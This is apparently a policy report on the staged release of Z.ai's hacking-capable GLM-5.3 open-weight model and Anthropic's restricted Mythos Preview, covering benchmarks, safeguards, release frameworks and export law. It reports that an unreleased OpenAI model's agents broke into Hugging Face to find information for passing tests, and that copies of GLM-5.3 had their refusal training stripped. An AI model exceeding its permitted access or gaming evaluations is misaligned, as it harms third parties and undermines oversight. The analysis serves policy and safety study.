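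Z.ai calculated the ExploitGym times from each model's usual output speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write almost three times as much as K3 in the same nominal two hours. K3 would need about six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 could in two, and GLM-5.3's two-hour result still leads K3's six-hour result by 105 tasks to 70.

Z.ai's ExploitBench score for K3 matches the 32% that NIST had published in July, but Z.ai may have copied that figure. The match also doesn't verify the score Z.ai gave its own model.

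According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, suggests that the surprise was how much the model also improved at exploiting vulnerabilities, which went beyond that goal.

### Two weeks of restricted access

Z.ai planned to give selected security partners access in controlled settings, then gradually admit more users. It would offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, through its "trusted access" programme. The Standard compares this with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving vetted organisations access to Mythos.

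SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service, which started at $18 a month, could use GLM-5.3 on launch day. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write instead that security partners got access first and broader access followed. The two accounts may cover different parts of the programme, with ordinary subscribers getting the model but not its most sensitive functions.

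Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It wanted these safeguards to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training was part of the published weights, and modified copies that refused almost nothing appeared within days. Axios reports that Z.ai had acknowledged in its launch announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

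Little is known about what the testing found. The 16 benchmarks on Z.ai's model card all measure capability. The card gives no refusal rate and no results from retraining the model as an attacker might. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but Cornelißen concluded in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that nobody outside the company could judge what the two weeks had achieved.

### The licence

noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article from an Italian IT company, explains the licence that came with the weights. It is almost the same as the MIT licence, with one extra condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially, if it and its affiliates have earned more than $10 billion over any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

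This is an unusual attempt to keep some control over safety after release. Z.ai could, for example, refuse to approve a large cloud company that did not monitor for misuse. But the threshold is 500 times the $20 million in K3's licence, so the condition covers only very large companies, which are probably the most likely to monitor their customers anyway. A start-up selling an uncensored version would fall far below the threshold.

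Z.ai also published GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion weights, under the plain MIT licence, without the extra condition. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times, compared with about 94,000 times for the main model.

### What outsiders found afterwards

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Kumari reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the US frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks. Some of the US models in that comparison were available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 was less far behind the models that other users could access.

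Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack on Chrome's V8 engine. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. In UK AISI and CAISI's July tests, neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 had completed an attack on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws. If Fasano and colleagues made ten attempts at each flaw, GLM-5.3 must have built complete attacks on at least five flaws.

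On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of what a program did next in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

The team also had researchers work with the model on real software:

| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A browser's JavaScript engine, with no known flaws supplied | Public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome |
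| Result | An attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer | An attack that combined both flaws on a different type of processor |
| Human attention | Under an hour | 20 minutes |
| Model's working time | About a day | 8 hours |
| Cost of running the model | Not reported | $20.40 |

These results are more worrying than the benchmark scores because the browser flaws were previously unknown. The researchers reported them to the browser's maintainer. They also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and software for network devices. But Anthropic's researchers spent those 20 minutes, and they could choose a promising target and recognise a working attack. A beginner might need much longer or fail, and Kumari mentions no test with beginners.

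Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, though it had little to gain commercially from reporting that a free model nearly matched Mythos Preview. It also says the results broadly matched CAISI's, which is some reassurance. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, only slightly below the 57.2% that CAISI had earlier measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai, Anthropic and the US government have very different interests, so their rough agreement makes the result fairly trustworthy.

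The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Pogorelec reports that Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, which required it to choose a route, carry out dependent steps and recover from mistakes. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 may therefore trail closed models on long attacks by more than CAISI's figure of four months, as earlier open models did.

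Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training. Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw much easier to spot, and it sometimes gave the model its first clue.

Memorization may have raised the CyberGym score too, since that test uses known flaws. Z.ai restricted internet access during the test and removed the code's version history, but a model can still reproduce what was in its training data. Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models, so memorization may have raised their scores as well. Memorization can't explain how GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser.

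### What the same weights could become

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and CAISI had assessed them in July, only weeks before GLM-5.3's jump in exploit building.

Testing GLM-5.2 as released therefore gave little indication of how well a capable team could teach it to hack. OpenAI had raised gpt-oss's hacking scores by no more than four percentage points by retraining it. The scores aren't directly comparable, but Z.ai's much larger gain suggests that the result of a worst-case fine-tuning test depends heavily on the testers' effort.

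Few attackers could have repeated Z.ai's work. The company used AI agents to build large numbers of practice environments, and some exercises took the model days. A government with a strong AI programme might manage something similar starting from GLM-5.2, even without access to GLM-5.3. But most people who can run a model can't train one, and keeping GLM-5.3 closed would have denied them this level of skill.

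### The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues wrote it as a companion to an existing framework for frontier models in general. They ask developers to weigh up four things:

- where and how people will use the model
- who might misuse it
- what it can do without safeguards
- how well society can withstand the harm

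The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next if people fixed enough software in between. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula for combining the four.

They argue that open releases should have a lower capability threshold than closed ones, because a developer has to judge an open model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of its weights.

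Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would offer a closed model that scores up to 60 on a test of exploit building, because it expects monitoring to catch most misuse. It might set the limit at 45 for a model with published weights, because it could not monitor how people used it. Under these limits, the developer could sell a model that scored 54 as a service but could not publish its weights.

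The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the refusals or retrain the model for harm | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra safeguards | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

The general framework's controls for yellow-zone models are identity checks on customers, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures apply once the weights are public, and that only the safety training remains.

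The yellow zone can therefore only be temporary for an open-weight developer. The developer can offer a yellow model to vetted researchers or through a hosted service indefinitely, but once it publishes the weights, the risk has to be acceptable without those restrictions, which is the test for the green zone. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework leaves the response to hosting sites and others.

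Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't say which zone it was in. Access was restricted from 14 to 28 August, which looks like yellow-zone treatment. Under their framework, GLM-5.3 should have been green by 28 August, including in versions that never refuse, but they don't explain how it became green.

They do write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But they cite Z.ai's launch statement of 14 August, which could only describe the company's plans. Some of them work at Z.ai and presumably know what happened, but they give no evaluation results.

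### The defenders' case for publishing

Z.ai argued that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced tools, and that open-source developers and small security teams should have them too. It launched Open Source Shield alongside GLM-5.3. The programme is meant to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model for defensive work.

Saxe had made a related complaint about the previous model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He wrote that defenders could not get Mythos, while attackers could now secretly run an open model that was nearly as capable. He expected a black market in hosted open-weight models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. On this view, attackers already have powerful tools, so holding back better ones mostly hurts defenders.

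Some defenders clearly need a model that nobody can switch off or restrict. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model would not analyse a flaw in his own software. Companies may also want to keep confidential code on their own machines.

Hosted access would be enough for many other defenders. An open-source project's code is already public, so its maintainers reveal no secrets by having Z.ai scan it, and Open Source Shield offered such scans before the weights came out. A trusted access programme can also lift the refusals for people it has checked, although that helps little during an attack if the checks take a week. The added benefit of publishing the weights goes mostly to teams with private code and to those that a vetting programme would reject or keep waiting.

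Attackers gain from the same independence. Cornelißen thinks GLM-5.3's release helped them less than the headlines implied, because the model needs such powerful hardware. Even the most heavily compressed copy is 217 gigabytes, and a desktop computer costing about €10,000 can only just hold a moderately compressed one. He argues that anyone who can afford that computer could have paid $20 for access through an interface. That is true, but avoiding a provider's monitoring could easily be worth €10,000 to a criminal group.

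OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that such warnings might overstate the threat, since K3 had failed to complete any browser attacks in July. That was a fair point in August, but Anthropic's results have since made it out of date.

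### Could a test result have stopped the release?

Z.ai controlled the weights until 28 August and was already earning money from GLM-5.3 as a service. It could have kept the weights private and continued selling the service for months, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

It is much less clear that Z.ai would have used this power. The company announced the delay, the approximate release date and the 54.4% ExploitBench score on the same day, so it had already decided to publish the model despite knowing about the capability that justified the delay. The remaining work was mostly on safeguards. If these had failed their tests, Z.ai might have spent another month on refusal training, with little lasting effect.

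Z.ai did make publication conditional on completing the assessments, and a company that expects good results may reasonably announce a date in advance. Z.ai's security partners might have found something bad enough to change its mind. But Z.ai never said publicly what result would have kept the weights closed, so outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.3 could have failed the assessments.

The framework suggests that a better justification for the delay is to give defenders time to fix their software. If they fixed enough, the same model would do less harm when it came out. Z.ai's public register of software flaws gives some idea of their progress. An earlier article by noze counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects on 18 August, including 1,097 of critical or high severity. Outside security teams had submitted most of them as part of a wider programme, so the total doesn't measure GLM-5.3's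 own ability. Z.ai had disclosed only 53, and the other 98% were still under embargo.

An embargo gives maintainers time to prepare a fix before attackers hear about a flaw, and some of the embargoed flaws may have had fixes by the end of August. But ten days after that count, anyone could download a model that could find similar flaws independently. If Z.ai had wanted to help defenders as much as possible, it could have tied the release to progress in fixing the flaws on the register, for example by waiting until maintainers had fixed 90% of the critical ones.

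On the available evidence, testing affected when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights and who could use the model's most sensitive functions before then, but not whether the weights were published. The release was staged, with no sign of a rule that could have prevented the final stage. Z.ai could have committed in July to a simple rule, such as withholding the weights of any model that built complete attacks on Chrome's engine in more than 5% of attempts. Anthropic measured a rate of 12% for GLM-5.3, so under that rule its weights would have stayed on Z.ai's servers.

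## Claude Mythos Preview: what restricting a closed model still achieves

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, whereas Anthropic has kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private and from the start let only selected organisations use the model. Anthropic announced this on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), where it wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

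Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so it tried to give defenders a head start.

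### How long the head start lasted

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic had predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts as one, anyone who planned on having six months got only 87 days. The prediction may still prove right, because it was about many companies and Z.ai is only one.

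Some of the first partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so they had more than 143 days. About 150 more organisations joined the programme on 2 June and had at most 87 days.

Whether the head start ended on 28 August depends on how similar Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are. In Anthropic's tests, they built complete attacks on Chrome's V8 engine about equally often. They also appear about equal on CyberGym, where DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* gives Mythos Preview 83.1%, just over one percentage point below the score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3.

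But building an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and Mythos Preview may be better at the others. It was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's cyber ranges, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. These are different tests, so they can't rank the two models, but they are a good reason not to call them equal. After 143 days, anyone could download a model roughly as good as Mythos Preview at attacking one browser engine, but the head start may have lasted longer for more extended attacks.

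### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total.

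Anthropic publishes fuller figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic updated them on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
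| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unfixed flaws tripled even though the share that had been fixed doubled. If the totals of reported and fixed flaws grew steadily between the two dates, maintainers had fixed about 415 of some 3,700 reported flaws, or roughly one in nine, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. At their rate of just over three fixes a day, they would need almost four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

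These figures are a rough guide to what the restriction achieved. They cover flaws found by all Claude models since November 2025, and they leave out some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those flaws may not be real. A fix also protects only the people who install it.

Outsiders could confirm little of this at first. VulnCheck, a security company, noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories in May, but its dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws almost three weeks later. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the difference.

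Maintainers seemed to prioritize the serious flaws. By 22 May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical (14%), compared with about 2% of the others.

Finding flaws had become much easier than checking and fixing them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By convention, the finder waits 90 days after reporting a flaw to the maintainer before publishing it. Any flaw that Anthropic reported after 30 May was therefore still within those 90 days when GLM-5.3 became available to download.

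Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Anthropic says its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. For these companies, having staff who could change the code immediately may have mattered more than having access to the most powerful model.

### What Anthropic could still control

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for the general release of a model with Mythos-level hacking skill, and that it knew of no other developer that did. By 12 June, it had released Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity safeguards, while limiting Mythos 5 to vetted users.

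In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that someone would probably find a way round Fable 5's safeguards eventually. It tried to make this difficult, and it monitored use so that it could stop successful attacks quickly. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to study such attacks, although some customers disliked this.

If a developer catches someone misusing a closed model, it can close the account, block the technique and warn the likely victim. The banned user can still switch to GLM-5.3, but they will need powerful hardware or a host that won't report them, and they may have to settle for a weaker model. These obstacles should stop more casual users than well-funded criminals. What the developer learns about the attack remains useful even if the user switches models.

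A developer can also withdraw a closed model from everyone, which would have been impossible with DeepSeek's open-weight R1, even under a government order. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the withdrawal the same day.

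The same episode shows that customers who rely on a closed model can lose access to it. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a technique that had identified a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the reason for cutting off customers everywhere was fairly weak.

Anthropic could also relax its safeguards for people it trusted. On 6 October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals models that block fewer requests. The programme now has three levels of access, and members of Project Glasswing will move to one of them. If Anthropic finds that it has trusted the wrong person, it can reverse the decision.

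Monitoring helps only if the developer does it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing needed. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own test caused the attack.

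### When safeguards block the defender

Hugging Face's investigation of that attack shows that strict safeguards can have drawbacks. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's systems, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's tests.

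Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. It tried closed models first, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these included real attack commands and malicious code.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. It advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

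People drew different lessons from the incident. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who saw no reason to limit US models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". But the company wrote in its report that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

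The report's conclusion fits the evidence better than Sacks's does. A provider could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance. GLM-5.2 was also enough for Hugging Face, though it was far worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, because Hugging Face only needed a competent model that would read malicious code. Its experience is a good argument for keeping capable open-weight models available, but a much weaker one for publishing a model with Mythos Preview's skills.

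Project Glasswing also left most defenders out. By June, it included about 200 organisations, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the true number is 200,000, about one in a thousand had access.

### Rivals' releases in company rules

A company that restricts its own model faces these drawbacks even if a rival publishes a similar one. Two leading developers have allowed for this in their safety policies.

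OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards", so it may lower its own requirements. It first has to confirm rigorously that the situation has arisen, and then meet three conditions:

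- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it might do so between two closed developers. If a rival blocks 90% of harmful requests and OpenAI blocks 99%, OpenAI has to stay above 90%. Published weights remove that minimum, because a copy of GLM-5.3 without refusals blocks almost nothing and nobody monitors it. Nearly any safeguard on a closed model would be more protective.

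The main remaining limit is therefore the overall risk. OpenAI would have to judge how much harm its model could add when people can already download a similar one. As with gpt-oss, that amount shrinks with every capable open release.

The clause does not let OpenAI lower a model's capability rating. In biology, for example, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can't lower a model's rating from High. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards, outsiders could at least see that it had done so for a model it still considered dangerous.

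This version of the framework may not last. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced a rewrite. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update when it rated OpenAI's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 four days earlier, but OpenAI said Astra needed stronger safeguards, so it was not using a rival's release as a reason to relax them.

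In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training a model if the necessary safety measures were not ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a pause does little for safety if a less careful company overtakes the one that paused. But such a rule makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to hurry.

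Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after the new policy took effect, so dropping the old promise did not stop it from holding a model back. But at the time, Anthropic believed it was at least six months ahead of most rivals. Restricting a model is much harder to justify to customers and investors if an equivalent is available elsewhere.

### Is a delay worth having?

The argument that a temporary restriction is futile goes roughly like this:

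1. Another developer will publish a comparable model within months.
2. Attackers can then use that model, so the restriction no longer stops them.
3. Until then, the restriction also keeps the tool from most defenders.
4. It therefore costs defenders something and gives them nothing lasting in return.

GLM-5.3 largely supports the first two claims when it comes to building browser exploits. Its release also suggests that a closed developer can't easily extend its lead by restricting access to its best model. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so Z.ai is unlikely to have trained GLM-5.3 on large numbers of its answers, yet GLM-5.3 nearly caught up at building these exploits in under five months.

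An attacker in September can't use a flaw fixed in June against a computer with the update installed. Mozilla's 271 fixes remain in place after the restriction ends. Anyone who calls the delay futile would have to show that defenders wasted the time or would have fixed as much without it.

Anthropic argues that the whole purpose of the restriction was to allow time for repairs. The restriction succeeded only if defenders fared better than they would have if everyone had received Mythos Preview in April. Maintainers of volunteer-run software probably did, because they already had more reports than they could handle and a general release would have helped attackers more than it helped them. Companies with their own security staff might have gained more from wider access. Nobody has measured how many attacks the delay prevented, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

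The case also assumes that defenders can finish enough of the work before the delay ends. In open-source software, they had fixed perhaps only one reported flaw in nine by 28 August. A further 30 days at the same rate would have added only about 100 fixes.

Doubling the rate of repairs from 22 May to 28 August would have fixed about as many flaws as another 98 days of delay. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations. That is up to $25 of model use for every dollar that a security group could spend on people. Some partners used the model to write fixes as well as find flaws, so not all of the credits added to the backlog. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

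## Laws that apply before and after weights are published

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, and Z.ai chose to publish GLM-5.3. Laws can remove that choice from developers, but they can do much more before the weights are public than afterwards. By November 2026, the European Union and California had rules in force that can cover open-weight models, New York had passed some, and China had published a draft.

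| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Tests, risk reduction and notice to regulators for the largest models | Fines, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California and New York | Published safety plans and reports for the largest models | Incident reports and fines |
| China (draft) | An export licence for leading models, automatic for open-source releases | Published models fall outside the rules |
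| US export controls | Licences for some closed models | Little direct control over published weights |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts four main duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. They have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two, since publication already makes much of that information available. The licence has to let anyone use, change and share the model, so K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence sets a condition for larger hosting companies.

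The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning models whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to study but no less dangerous, which is a good reason not to exempt open models at this level. Their developers must test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though the last duty has little point once anyone can download the weights.

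The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, this notice is especially valuable for planned open releases, because enforcing the rules may be harder once the model is released.

A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues write that it encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that use the model, because misuse of an open-weight model is hard to monitor.

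Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For small developers, the fixed sum is the higher limit. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, although 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

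An order to withdraw an open-weight model can cover the developer's own files and hosted service, but not anyone else's copy. The threat of a fine may still make the developer more careful with its next release if it wants to do business in Europe. As of late November 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have ordered any open-weight developer to withdraw a model.

### California and New York

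California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It has no exemption for open weights. A developer must publish a report on the model before or at release. Developers that earn more than $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but it can't use test results to block a release.

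California's threshold excludes many of the models relevant to this report. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs behind Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26, so SB 53's release rules would not cover K3 or GLM-5.3.

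New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have written an evaluation gate into law. Lawmakers dropped the clause when they aligned the act with California's law.

### Federal testing and export controls

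No federal law requires a developer to submit an open-weight model for testing before publishing it. President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The federal government has since tested open models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This is similar to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) earlier recommendation to monitor open models without restricting them.

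The government has been much more forceful with export controls, though not on open weights. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration put the weights of certain closed models under export control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models with published weights. A company might therefore need a licence to send private weights abroad, but it needed none to publish them worldwide. The exclusion makes sense for a file that anyone can already download, but less sense for weights that a developer is about to publish, because a licence requirement would have no effect once they are published. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

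The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also an export control. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that the Commerce Department imposed it in an unpublished letter that required a licence for any foreign user. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

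Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks what counts as an export when the weights stay in the United States and customers abroad use the model through a cloud service. Publishing weights is a much clearer transfer of technology, but once they are published, the government no longer has a service to interrupt.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are one candidate, since most users of a model as large as K3 will depend on them. A government could require hosts on its territory to check their customers and watch for misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends that policymakers focus on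 the companies that provide access, and calls for an end to export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

Limits on chip exports are another possible control. They can slow the training of the next model or make large-scale retraining harder, but they do little to restrict someone who already has the weights and enough hardware to run them. Small models, and large ones hosted in other countries, would escape both kinds of control.

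Export controls also cover only part of the problem, because an American who downloads a model to attack an American hospital hasn't exported anything. Just Security makes this point about domestic misuse and adds that requiring developers to verify their users would destroy the core of open access. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so US export law would have to deal with technology entering the country.

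### China's October draft

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues write that the rules focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities.

The Chinese government sent mixed signals in July 2026. President Xi encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech, but The Wire China reports that he also warned about how AI was advancing. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that the Commerce Ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about tighter export controls, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad.

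On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
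- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

The size condition is a poor guide to danger. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models with more than two trillion weights, including K3 but none from Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. If both were new releases, the size condition would require a licence for K3 but not for GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at building attacks. GLM-5.3 might still need a licence under the top-ten condition, but the draft does not specify who would rank the models, and it counts measures such as training efficiency alongside performance.

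For most open releases, the licence would probably amount to little more than notifying the government. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that, according to the ministry, open-source releases would get automatic licences, so exports could go ahead once a company had registered them. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls.

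The draft is stricter about hacking. It would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, if it meets specified thresholds. Automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, so a developer whose model was prohibited couldn't get one. If the prohibition could apply to a general model, the rule would come close to the 2023 plan, with the state deciding instead of the developer.

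However, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, notes that the category may depend on whether a system is designed mainly for sensitive uses. A general coding model might therefore fall outside the ban. The draft restricts but does not prohibit AI that helps people find software flaws, which GLM-5.3 does well.

A developer could give foreign customers access to a restricted model through its own interface without an export licence, but installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. This distinction is roughly right for safety, because a developer that hosts its own model can monitor how it is used. But the ministry is concerned with the transfer of technology, and a Chinese developer could sell foreigners access to a capable hacking model without monitoring them.

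Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, although the draft is not final. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a Chinese news report, cites a state media account as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases by 22 October. The two registrations are consistent with Thorbecke's interpretation, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that the proposal is a sign that Beijing is not closing off open models now but wants it known that it can.

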